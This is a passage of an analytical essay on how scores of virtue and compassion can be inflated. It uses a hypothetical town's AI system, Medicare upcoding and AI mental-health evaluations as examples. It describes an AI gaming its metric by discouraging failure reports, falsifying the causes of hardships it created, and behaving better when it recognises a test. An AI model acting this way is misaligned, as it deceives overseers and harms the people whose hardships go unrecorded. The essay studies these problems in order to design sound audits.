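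The town's designers could borrow his 90% criterion. The courses for group B raise the rate by 0.10, so the score fails the test if relabelling alone can raise the rate by 0.09. All four recounts raise it by more than that. The number of lists the system tries also matters. If it excludes twenty hardships at random, the rate stays at 0.60 on average. If it draws up 41 random lists of exclusions and keeps the most favourable, the rate will typically rise to about 0.65, half the increase the courses produce. A rule against deliberately excluding failures would not prevent this, because each list is random.

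Passing the test does not show that a score is useful. A score fixed at 0.60 would pass because relabelling could not change it, but it also would not rise if residents showed more courage. The designers should therefore also check that the score rises when residents actually respond better. Even then, a capable system may find ways of relabelling that the designers did not think to test.

### When a fixed definition is wrong

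Fixing definitions in advance can also lock in mistakes. The designers might count rescuing people from floods as courage but forget to include reporting an employer for dumping waste in a river. If they refuse to change the rules, people who report their employers will get no credit for it in each year's score, and the system will have no incentive to support them.

A bad definition can penalize improvement. NHS England's *ECDS Publication Changes November 2025* (2025) explains that when a major emergency department transfers patients to an urgent treatment centre, the department's waiting-time performance looks worse. NHS England decided to publish figures for 12-hour waits at every type of department to give hospitals more reason to improve their services. This broader definition corrects a fault in the measure, though it might look like dilution.

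Changes to these definitions should be slow and public, and the system should not benefit from them. NHS England followed part of this approach after the dispute over A&E figures. It moved data on the new kinds of patient into a separate collection while it reviewed how to count them. In November 2025, it began publishing four-hour results for major departments from a newer data source alongside the existing series, which remained the official measure.

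The town could do the same by scoring the system under the old rules until the end of the year and publishing a trial score under the new ones. An outside panel would decide whether to adopt the new definition on its merits, without seeing the trial score. If the panel adopted it, the designers would rescore the previous year under the new rules, so that the system got credit only for actual improvement. One drawback is that the man who reported his employer would wait up to a year for recognition.

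Rescoring removes the jump in the score when the rules change, but the new rules still affect what the system does afterwards. Residents respond well to annoyances 95% of the time, and the town's overall rate is 77.5% once annoyances count, so each extra late bus raises the score. The panel therefore needs to ask whether a new definition is more accurate and what the system could gain under it.

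## Making the recorded hardship differ from the real hardship

The score depends on what is recorded, even when the definitions are sound and the judges are honest. If a resident never reports a flood, no panel can decide whether she met it with courage. Apparent exposure is the recorded hardship, which may differ from the hardship that occurred. When it does, the score can rise without any change in the events, the responses or the rules.

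### The observed rate

Suppose the town has H hardships and residents meet a share R of them virtuously. Call the rest failures. The records include each virtuous response with probability a and each failure with probability b. On average, the file then contains aRH virtuous responses and b(1 − R)H failures. H cancels out when the designers calculate the rate, which leaves

R′ = Ra / (Ra + (1 − R)b).

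In an ordinary year, R is 0.6. If the file includes every virtuous response (a = 1) but only half the failures (b = 0.5), the designers see 60 virtuous responses and 20 failures, and the observed rate is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Losing half the failures therefore raises the score by 0.15, while the courses for group B raise the true rate by only 0.10.

The formula is simpler as a ratio of successes to failures:

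R′/(1 − R′) = R/(1 − R) × a/b.

The true ratio is 60/40 = 1.5, and the missing failures double it to 3. The distortion depends only on a/b, so a file that loses half of the successes and half of the failures still gives a rate of 0.6. If brave people keep quiet about what they did and everyone else reports faithfully (a = 0.5, b = 1), the observed rate falls to 30/70, or about 0.43.

Standardizing over the two groups helps only a little. With half the failures missing, group A appears to respond well 95% of the time and group B 46%, so the standardized rate is 0.70. Missing failures also raise the net score, because their disvalue is not counted, and an empty file gets the highest possible score, zero.

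### Failures that nobody records

People who cope badly have reasons to stay silent. Someone who left a neighbour in a flooded house may be ashamed, and someone who is overwhelmed may not have the energy to fill in a form. Kalisch and colleagues warn that participants in resilience studies may not report stressors that threaten their self-esteem. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, the observed rate is 0.71. If people instead left out events that barely troubled them, a would be lower, so self-reports don't always make the town look better than it is.

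Hospitals provide a measured example of missing failures. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals' own systems contained harm events that an earlier federal investigation had found. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that, of 266 harm events about which 154 hospitals responded, the hospitals had not recorded 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. For these events, b was therefore between 0.35 and 0.51. The study doesn't show how completely hospitals recorded their successes, which the formula also requires.

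Hospitals also failed to report some of the events they had recorded. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had definitely recorded, and they reported five. Fifteen is a small number, but the example shows how losses in recording and reporting multiply. If the town's clerks recorded half the failures and passed on a third of those, b would be 1/6 and the observed rate would be 0.90.

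A fixed list of hardships offers some protection, because if a listed flood has no report, the omission is easy to notice. But the designers still have to decide how to interpret a missing report. If twenty failures are missing and the designers assume that the system prevented those hardships, counting each one as a success gives a score of 80/100 = 0.80, and crediting each one at the group's expected response gives about 0.675. The score stays at 0.60 only if they treat a missing report as a failure, which would penalize the system for hardships it really did prevent.

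### Overstated severity and disguised causes

The system can also leave every event in the file and exaggerate how bad it was. In the earlier example with 60 mild and 40 severe hardships, the expected and observed numbers of virtuous responses were both 60. Now suppose the file describes twenty of the mild hardships as severe. At the reference population's response rates of 80% and 30%, the expected number falls to

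0.8 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 50,

and observed over expected rises from 1 to 60/50 = 1.2.

Direct standardization doesn't solve this. Suppose residents had met 16 of the 20 relabelled hardships well. The town would then appear to have met 28 of 60 severe hardships well instead of 12 of 40, raising its rate for severe hardships from 30% to 47%. With a fixed mix of 60% mild and 40% severe, the standardized rate would rise from 0.60 to about 0.67.

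A system can raise its score by disguising the cause of a hardship. Suppose the system bursts fifty pipes in group A and the file lists frost as the cause. The designers then count the resulting hardships as exogenous instead of excluding them, and the score rises from 0.60 to (60 + 45)/150 = 0.70.

Both kinds of false record become more valuable as the score is calculated more carefully. The table shows how much each would add to the score. The last row uses the earlier penalty of 0.0125 for each hardship the system causes beyond the baseline.

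| Score | Describing twenty mild hardships as severe | Blaming frost for fifty burst pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rate | 0 | 0 |
| Observed over expected, without excluding caused hardship | +0.20 | 0 or more, depending on recorded severity |
| Rate that excludes caused hardship | 0 | +0.10 |
| The same rate with a penalty | 0 | +0.725 |

Under the plain rate, bursting the pipes raises the score whether or not anybody knows the cause, so lying about it gains nothing. If caused hardship is excluded, the system gains from bursting the pipes only if it hides the cause, which gives it a reason to lie. With the penalty, an honest record would give a score of 0.60 − 0.625 = −0.025, while a false one would give 0.70. The designers needn't go back to the plain rate, but the stricter the score, the better the records of severity and cause need to be.

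Causes can be hard to establish even when nobody is lying. OR Manager (2025) reports that in 20% of the cases where hospitals failed to record a harm event, they said they couldn't distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying condition. A town would have similar trouble deciding whether an old pipe burst because of its age or because the system had raised the water pressure.

### Diagnosis coding in Medicare

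The best-measured case of an incentive changing recorded severity is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. The government pays a plan more for members expected to need more care. It estimates their needs with a risk score based partly on recorded diagnoses, so a plan gains by recording more of them. Traditional Medicare pays most doctors and hospitals for the services they provide, so they have less reason to record every condition.

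KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) illustrates the incentive with an imaginary 73-year-old who has diabetes and heart failure. His plan would receive $10,943 a year for him. If the plan reviews his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, it receives $12,911, or 18% more. The diagnosis may be correct, but the payment is still too high on average because the government calibrates the risk score on traditional Medicare patients, whose doctors often leave that diagnosis out. Similarly, the town could gain an advantage over the reference towns by recording severe hardships more thoroughly than they do, even if every entry were true.

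Different people join the two programmes, so comparing the programmes' average risk scores would not isolate this effect. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, instead followed the average risk score of everyone in a local market as private plans gained members. Switching programmes doesn't change how ill the people in a market are, so a rise in the market's average score suggests a change in coding. Geruso and Layton estimated that people in private plans had risk scores 6–16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare.

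The gap is shrinking but remains. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that coding made the risk scores of private plans' patients about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare, and projects a gap of about 10% for 2026. The government reduces all these scores by 5.9% to compensate, which leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion. A 4% error in the town's expected responses would raise the ratio of observed to expected responses from 1 to about 1.04. The course that improved residents' responses to severe hardships raised that ratio to only 1.07.

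MedPAC says that private plans may document illness more completely and that some submit fraudulent diagnoses. It adds that the available data often cannot separate these causes, so the gap does not measure fraud. Cutting every plan's scores by the same percentage also corrects some plans too much and others too little. About 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding in 2024 was smaller than the cut, while eight insurers had average scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's. If the town's designers reduced every district's recorded severity by the same percentage, they would penalize the districts that kept honest records.

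Changing which diagnoses count has been more successful. A new risk model, phased in between 2024 and 2026, removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that were especially open to strategic recording (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026, *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*). Government staff estimated that if the new model had applied in 2022, only 1.5 to 2 percentage points of excess would have remained after the standard cut. Adler and colleagues think this probably overstates the real improvement, because it assumes insurers would not have changed their behaviour.

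Insurers may also adapt to the next rule. From 2027, the government will mostly ignore diagnoses that insurers add from a patient's records without linking them to a medical visit. In the *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, expects this change to reduce payments by 1.53% and the underlying trend in coding to raise risk scores by 2.5% that year. KFF points out that insurers could weaken the rule by linking more of these diagnoses to visits.

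### Learning to discourage reports

Recorded severity can rise without anyone planning it. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) cites a definition of upcoding as giving a patient a higher complexity level than they would have if payment didn't depend on complexity. This definition doesn't mention motive. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, a review of hospital payment, uses "upcoding" only for deliberate exaggeration and "DRG creep" for a broader drift towards higher recorded severity, which may be unintentional or partly reflect better documentation. It describes a study of about 37.9 million hospital discharges in five US states that attributed up to two-thirds of the growth in the highest-intensity cases to coding behaviour.

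An AI system could likewise learn to distort its records without planning to. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the function that calculates a reward from tampering with the information the function receives. Rewriting the definition of courage would be an example of the first, and keeping failures out of the file would be an example of the second. Either can increase the reward an agent observes. The paper leaves open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to exploit this, noting that competence often comes before comprehension. Its argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often trained systems discourage reports.

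Suppose an AI assistant in the town answers calls from residents who want to report a hardship. The training procedure makes small random changes to the assistant's manner and keeps those followed by a higher recorded score. One change makes the assistant ask callers who coped badly why they didn't do more. A few of these callers feel judged and don't call again after their next hardship. If this reduces b from 1 to 0.95, the observed rate rises from 0.600 to 0.612, so the procedure keeps the question. This can happen without the assistant having any concept of hiding failures, and the question may look like helpful follow-up to anyone reading the transcripts.

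The incentive also grows as people fall silent. A further drop in b from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the observed rate by 0.019, compared with 0.012 for the first drop. The causal path runs

action → residents' willingness to report → recorded failures → score.

A fixed hardship set does not necessarily break this path, since residents can stay silent about a flood the system did not cause.

### Independent measurement and random audits

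The most direct defence is to have someone else measure exposure. In the hospital study, outside reviewers found harm that the hospitals' own systems had missed. The town's council could hire surveyors who don't report to the system and whose budget it doesn't control. But if the system also runs housing repairs and benefits, residents may fear losing that help if they complain to anyone, and so give distorted answers even to independent surveyors.

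Auditors also have to look beyond the file. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard for company auditors, warns that confirming the debts a company has recorded cannot be relied on to reveal those it left out. Likewise, checking every flood in the town's file would not reveal the floods missing from it. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* explains that Medicare's validation audits sample a plan's members and look for diagnoses that lack support. This method suits overstated severity, but to find unrecorded failures, the town's auditors need to visit randomly chosen households, ask what happened there and compare the answers with the file.

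A small audit is enough to detect b = 0.5. If the file were supposed to contain every failure, auditors who checked five badly met hardships would find the problem 97% of the time, because the chance that all five are in the file is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But even careful clerks lose some records, so suppose the council accepts a file that omits 10% of failures. The auditors then check twelve badly met hardships and report a problem if at least four are missing from the file.

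| True recording rate for failures | Chance of an alarm with twelve cases |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 93% |

Since residents respond badly to 40% of hardships, the auditors would need to find about thirty hardships to get twelve failures. If the town has 1,000 households and each hardship falls on a different one, they would need to visit about 300 households. They should also check the virtuous responses they find, because the rate stays the same if the file omits successes and failures in equal proportion. They should choose the households at random after the year ends, so the system can't keep better records for the ones it expects them to visit.

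Correcting the score takes a larger audit. If six of the twelve failures are in the file, the best estimate is that each recorded failure represents two actual failures, which brings the score back from 0.75 to 0.60. But with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7. To estimate the share of missing failures to within 10 percentage points, the auditors would have to check about 29 of the year's 40 failures.

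All this assumes that the auditors hear about every failure in the households they visit. Suppose twenty failures are in the file and twenty are missing, and residents admit only half of the missing ones to the auditors. Even if the auditors visited every household, they would know of only thirty failures and would estimate b as 20/30, or about 0.67. The corrected score would be 60/90, also about 0.67, which is still higher than the true rate.

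### Outside records and several informants

Records kept for other purposes are harder for the system to influence. If the file lists frost as the cause of fifty burst pipes but the weather station recorded a mild week, the council has a reason to investigate. River gauges could show that a street probably flooded even if nobody there reported it.

Death records have helped to check diagnosis coding. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* used private plans' death rates to infer how much they inflated their members' recorded illness, allowing for the possibility that healthier people may choose certain plans. It estimated that this inflation averaged 8.4% in 2014 and ranged from 1.1% to 22.2% among the twenty largest contracts. Deaths are hard to falsify, but a plan that kept very sick people alive longer could look as if it had exaggerated how sick they were.

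Outside records also cover only some hardships. A weather station can help check a report of a flood, but not one of loneliness or daily humiliation by a manager. For those, the designers could ask several people, such as the resident, a neighbour and a visiting nurse. If each independently reports half of the failures, together they report 87.5% of them, and the observed rate falls from 0.75 to about 0.63. If all three know only about the same half, the extra informants add nothing.

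The overlap between two informants' reports can be used to estimate how many failures both missed. Suppose residents report twenty failures, neighbours report twenty, and ten appear in both lists. Neighbours reported half of the residents' list, so if the lists are independent, they probably reported about half of all failures, and the total is about 20 × 20/10 = 40. But public failures, such as refusing to help during a flood, tend to appear in both lists, while private ones appear in neither. If sixteen failures overlapped for this reason, the estimate would be only 25. Asking neighbours to report one another's failures could also make people less willing to ask for help.

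### When the sense of hardship changes

Some changes leave no false entry for an auditor to find. Kalisch and colleagues point out that an event may be stressful for one person and harmless to another, or affect the same person differently at another time of life. They also think that much of resilience lies in how people respond to a potentially stressful event, including whether it becomes stressful for them at all. An auditor can use their checklist of events to establish that a roof leaked, but not how hard the leak would have been on the homeowner if the system had never spoken to her.

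To estimate the AI assistant's average effect, the council could randomly assign some residents to it and others to a human adviser, then compare how seriously the two groups rated similar leaks. If the assistant's group rated them as milder, the assistant had probably changed how people saw their troubles. The council still wouldn't know what any particular resident would have felt otherwise, or whether the change had done her good. The auditor may hear the same honest answer from a resident who calls a leak trivial because she has regained her sense of proportion and from one who does so because the assistant has taught her to expect nothing better. If a positive outlook protects people, as the lockdown survey hinted, a ban on changing how residents see their hardships might also prevent useful help.

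## Setting the hardship in advance with simulated tests

The town's records can be distorted because someone has to find out about the hardships after they happen. An evaluator can avoid this by writing the hardships in advance, so that the scored party cannot choose, create or relabel them. This works best for scoring an AI model's own conduct, such as how compassionately it answers someone in distress, rather than the conduct of the people it serves. The evaluator can test many copies of the model on the same simulated distress without anyone suffering, because the distress is the kind of imaginary evil Moore allowed in his ideal world.

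For example, suppose the council wants to score the AI assistant that answers residents' calls. An evaluator writes 100 simulated calls, 60 about mild hardships and 40 about severe ones, and tests last year's assistant and this year's on all of them. Both versions handle 48 of the mild calls well, but last year's handles 12 of the severe calls well and this year's handles 20. The score rises from 0.60 to 0.68, and the mix of callers cannot explain the rise because both versions received the same calls. The assistant could not raise its score by flooding a street or making residents reluctant to report, since neither would change the calls.

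The evaluator can also repeat each call many times. This reduces the effect of luck on individual answers, but it doesn't cover kinds of calls the evaluator never thought to write.

### OpenAI's hard cases

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, made with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI tested the model on three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. An automated grader checked whether each response followed OpenAI's guidelines on desired behaviour. The table compares these results with OpenAI's estimates for ordinary use.

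| Subject of the conversations | Desired responses, August 2025 model | Desired responses, updated model | Fall in undesired responses on the test | Estimated fall in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI built its tests of how ChatGPT responds to distressed users around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). It selected conversations that were likely to produce undesired responses, so that the tests would leave room for improvement. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates are not representative of ordinary use, so an updated score of 92% does not mean that ChatGPT fails 8% of distressed users.

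Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next. Suppose two models each handle 90 of 100 cases well but fail on a different ten. The first model would score 0% and the second 100% on a test made up of the first model's failures, although they are equally good overall. This may partly explain why undesired responses fell further on two of the tests than in ordinary use. The estimates for ordinary use are better evidence that the model improved, but they come from OpenAI's own monitoring.

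Clinicians also compared the updated model with GPT-4o, an older model, on more than 1,800 responses. They found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from the updated model, depending on the subject, but they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. The 92% therefore measures how often responses fit OpenAI's guidelines as its grader applies them, and a different panel of clinicians might reach a different figure.

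### Transluce's simulated users

In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a larger, external evaluation of 77 variants of models that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many meant to be difficult cases. It generated more than 50,000 conversations between these users and the models, and automated judges scored the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour.

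More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory. Transluce checked the simulated users and the judges in several ways, including by having people label conversations.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for the older models GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but many would still help with a practical task whose purpose was a warning sign, such as writing a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same response, for instance when a model urges a user to seek support but still writes the note.

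The evaluation is less varied than its number of conversations suggests. If Transluce spread them evenly, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each simulated user. Those four conversations show how consistently a model treats one user. A reader judging how it treats distressed people in general has a sample of 157 users, many of whom Transluce made unusually difficult.

Most evaluators test a model through its API, the interface that programmers use, while most of the public uses a chatbot app, to which the developer may add instructions or safeguards. With special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Transluce compared the two, although it could test the older models only through the API because their developers had withdrawn them from the apps. It found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. The banners help the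 user, so they belong in a score for the product, but they are not evidence of compassion in the model's reply.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns each to compare APIs with the chat interfaces people use, which evaluators almost never test. When the researchers tested the same API endpoint two months apart, its behaviour completely reversed. An evaluator who sets the test cases in advance therefore also needs to record which version of the model answered them, and to test again after each update.

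### MentalHealthBench

Both evaluations concentrate on people in serious trouble. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute, 18.2% are highly serious and 28.3% are emergencies. The simulated users include adults, teenagers, carers and clinicians.

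For each conversation, two experts independently wrote criteria for a good response, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on how much the behaviour would help or harm the user. OpenAI generated four responses from each model and graded them with one of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that models had improved but still struggled to ask for the right context and judge how urgent a situation was.

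Separate criteria make the grading easier to check, but adding up their points can hide a serious failure. Suppose a response earns 8 points for directing the user to a crisis line and loses 8 for supplying something dangerous. Its total is 0, the same as a reply that does neither. The net score for the town had a similar weakness, since a good response could offset an additional harm. Reporting the two behaviours separately, as Transluce does, avoids this.

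### Who writes the cases and who grades them

A simulated test makes exposure to hardship exogenous only if the scored party has no control over the cases. OpenAI ran two of the three evaluations and was also one of the parties scored in them.

| | Cases | Definitions | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 tests | OpenAI, which favoured hard cases | OpenAI, after consulting clinicians | OpenAI's automated graders, with clinicians rating other responses |
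| Transluce's evaluation | Transluce, using patterns of real use from OpenAI and Anthropic | Transluce, with more than 30 clinical experts | Automated judges chosen by Transluce |
| MentalHealthBench | OpenAI | Experts recruited by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Diario TI concludes that MentalHealthBench's results are OpenAI's own findings and not an independent clinical validation. That seems right even if everyone involved was careful, because an automated grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and a company's idea of a good response may shape both its training and its test. But MentalHealthBench is open, so an outsider can run it with another grader and see whether the ranking changes.

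Transluce was more independent, but it still depended on OpenAI and Anthropic to describe what distressed users are like. Axios explains that the two companies scanned users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Transluce never saw the chats themselves. It has published a template of its agreements with the companies, along with the conversations, the simulated users and the scoring rules.

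Publishing the test cases lets critics check the work, but it also lets developers train their models on them. A model could then do well with those 157 simulated users without improving with anyone else. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing some cases as examples and keeping the rest secret until after the test.

Results also depend on what the evaluators count as a good response. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses conversations of up to 20 turns about suicidality, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, found that current models can perform remarkably well. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, citing TIME, describes a test in which Scale AI evaluated 25 models on 718 dialogues written by 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors. In about 35% of the dialogues, the models recognized the user's distress but offered no useful resources, such as a crisis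 line. Many of those responses would have counted as successes under a definition of compassion that required only recognition and warmth.

### The real mix of cases

An evaluator who fixes the mix of cases also decides how much each kind counts toward the score. Suppose one model handles everyday problems well but emergencies badly, while another handles both equally well. The table shows their scores, calculated from invented response rates, on MentalHealthBench's mix and on a milder mix of 95% everyday, 4% serious and 1% emergency cases.

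| | Everyday | Serious | Emergency | MentalHealthBench's mix | Milder mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 70% | 50% | 75% | 89% |
| Second model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The second model scores higher on the test, but the first would give more good responses in use. The right mix depends on the purpose. The milder mix predicts how often users would get a good response, but a bad response in an emergency can do far more harm, so there is reason to give emergencies extra weight. OpenAI acknowledges that MentalHealthBench does not cover topics in proportion to how often they come up in ChatGPT. If OpenAI also reports results for each level of severity, readers can apply their own weights.

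*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found that HealthBench, an earlier set of 5,000 health conversations, covers mental health topics unevenly. Of the 332 conversations about mental health, 26.8% (about 89) concerned postpartum depression, 4.5% suicidal crisis and 0.9% (about three) psychosis. If each conversation counted equally, a model that failed all three on psychosis would lose less than one percentage point from its mental health score.

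### Distress that the model brings about

A test of this kind starts with a user who is already in trouble, so it cannot measure how many people the model would upset in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Suppose a more flattering version doubled that number to 3,000 but still responded well to 97% of conversations that showed such attachment. The test score would stay at 97%, just as the town's rate stayed at 0.60 when hardship doubled. To detect the increase, OpenAI would have to track how many users become attached, preferably by giving the new version to a randomly chosen group of users.

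The distinction matters because deaths have been reported after long conversations with a chatbot. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that linked several such deaths to GPT-4o, and notes that these associations do not establish that the chatbot caused them. In OpenAI's own simulated long conversations about self-harm, newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These results are evidence about how the models answer distressed users, but much weaker evidence about whether months of use leave people more or less distressed.

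Long simulated conversations capture some of the harm a model causes, since a simulated user can become more deluded as the model agrees with her. But the model then affects the hardship in later turns, so that hardship is no longer set in advance. Suppose evaluators score each reply separately. One assistant calms eight of ten simulated callers with its first reply and fails the other two, who hang up, so it scores 8/10 = 0.80. Another mishandles all ten opening messages, keeps the callers distressed for nine more turns and answers each of those turns kindly, so it scores 90/100 = 0.90.

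It is probably better for the evaluators to let the conversation develop and give it one score, which includes whether the caller ended up better or worse off. If they fixed every message in advance, a caller who had just received good advice would carry on as if she hadn't.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that a conversation is a test. Suppose the town's assistant responds well 95% of the time when it recognizes a test and 80% of the time otherwise, and it recognizes 60% of the simulated calls. Its score is

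0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%,

while real callers get a good response 80% of the time. If a later version recognizes 90% of the simulated calls, the score rises to 93.5%, and real callers are no better off. The assistant does not need to intend any deception, because training on test-like conversations could produce the same pattern.

More realistic simulations should be harder for a model to recognize as tests. The patterns of real use that Transluce obtained help with this, and *K-Bench* directly compared its synthetic patients' conversations with real ones between people and AI models. But realism is hard to establish for this purpose, because a clinician may find a simulated patient convincing while a model detects some regularity in the wording that no clinician would notice. A sample of real conversations provides a better check. If a model scored much lower on them than on matched simulations,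 that would suggest the simulations had inflated its score.

### Asking people what they would do

For people, the closest equivalent to a simulated test is a vignette, a short description of a situation followed by a question about what the reader would do. The council could ask every resident whether they would carry an elderly neighbour out of a flooded house. Everyone would consider the same hardship without being exposed to a real flood, but people may not do what they say they would.

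*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared hypothetical and real choices in a version of the trolley problem, in which a person can harm one individual to save several others. Participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or redirect it to a single mouse. Those who faced the choice in the laboratory believed the shock was real, although no mouse received one. People who only imagined the choice were about twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who faced it. Participants' answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did in the laboratory, though the answers did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision.

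The second result is more serious for a virtue score. If everybody overstated their courage by 20 percentage points, the designers could subtract 20, but no such correction works if the people who give brave answers are not the ones who act bravely. However, the experiment tested a single choice about mice, and neither option was clearly the virtuous one. Vignettes might predict conduct better when people agree about what they ought to do and differ mainly in whether they would do it.

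The designers could make the test more realistic by staging hardships, but excluding hardship that the system caused would not protect residents from hardship caused by the evaluator. If an evaluator flooded 100 homes to see how the residents responded, the floods would be exogenous because the system had no part in them, but they would still harm the residents. With 60 virtuous responses and the values used earlier, the net score for the exercise would be −52, the same as for the town's ordinary year.

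A convincing fake, such as the shock in the mouse experiment, does less harm but still upsets people and requires deceiving them. It may also spoil later measurements, because once residents know that the council stages emergencies, some will hesitate in a real flood, suspecting another test. Drills with volunteers require no deception, but a drill that everyone knows is safe measures skill more than courage.

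### Sealed samples of real hardship

The alternative is to use hardships that happen anyway. Before the year begins, outsiders set the definitions they will use to judge the system's responses. They draw a random sample of the hardships, keep it secret from the system until the year is over, and then judge the responses. Nobody suffers for the sake of the test, and the responses are real.

The outsiders could also halve their work by judging a random sample of 50 of the town's 100 hardships, but this would introduce chance error. If the true rate is 0.60, the sample rate would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, which is half the effect of the courses for group B.

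The sample has to stay secret. If the system knew which 50 households the outsiders would visit, it could send volunteers only to those, and the sampled rate might rise to 0.80 while the rate in the other households stayed at 0.60.

Secrecy does not stop the system from changing the population that the outsiders sample. If the system bursts 50 pipes in group A, the expected rate in a random sample rises to 0.70, as it does in the town. The outsiders should therefore sample from the fixed hardship set, and standardize over groups in case the system has moved hardships from one group to another. They also need to visit homes as well as read the file, to find hardships that nobody reported.

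Developers could put their AI models through the same procedure by letting outsiders judge a sealed sample of real conversations, but the relevant ones are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten. Suppose a program that searches for such messages finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The outsiders would then have to read about 1,009 messages to find the nine relevant ones. If the developer supplied the search program, it would again have some control over which cases counted, so the outsiders should choose their own program and also read some of the messages that program didn't flag.

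They would also need access to people's most private conversations. Asking for consent protects users but can distort the sample, because someone who received a cruel or useless answer may not want a stranger to read it. Unreported failures distort the town's file in a similar way.
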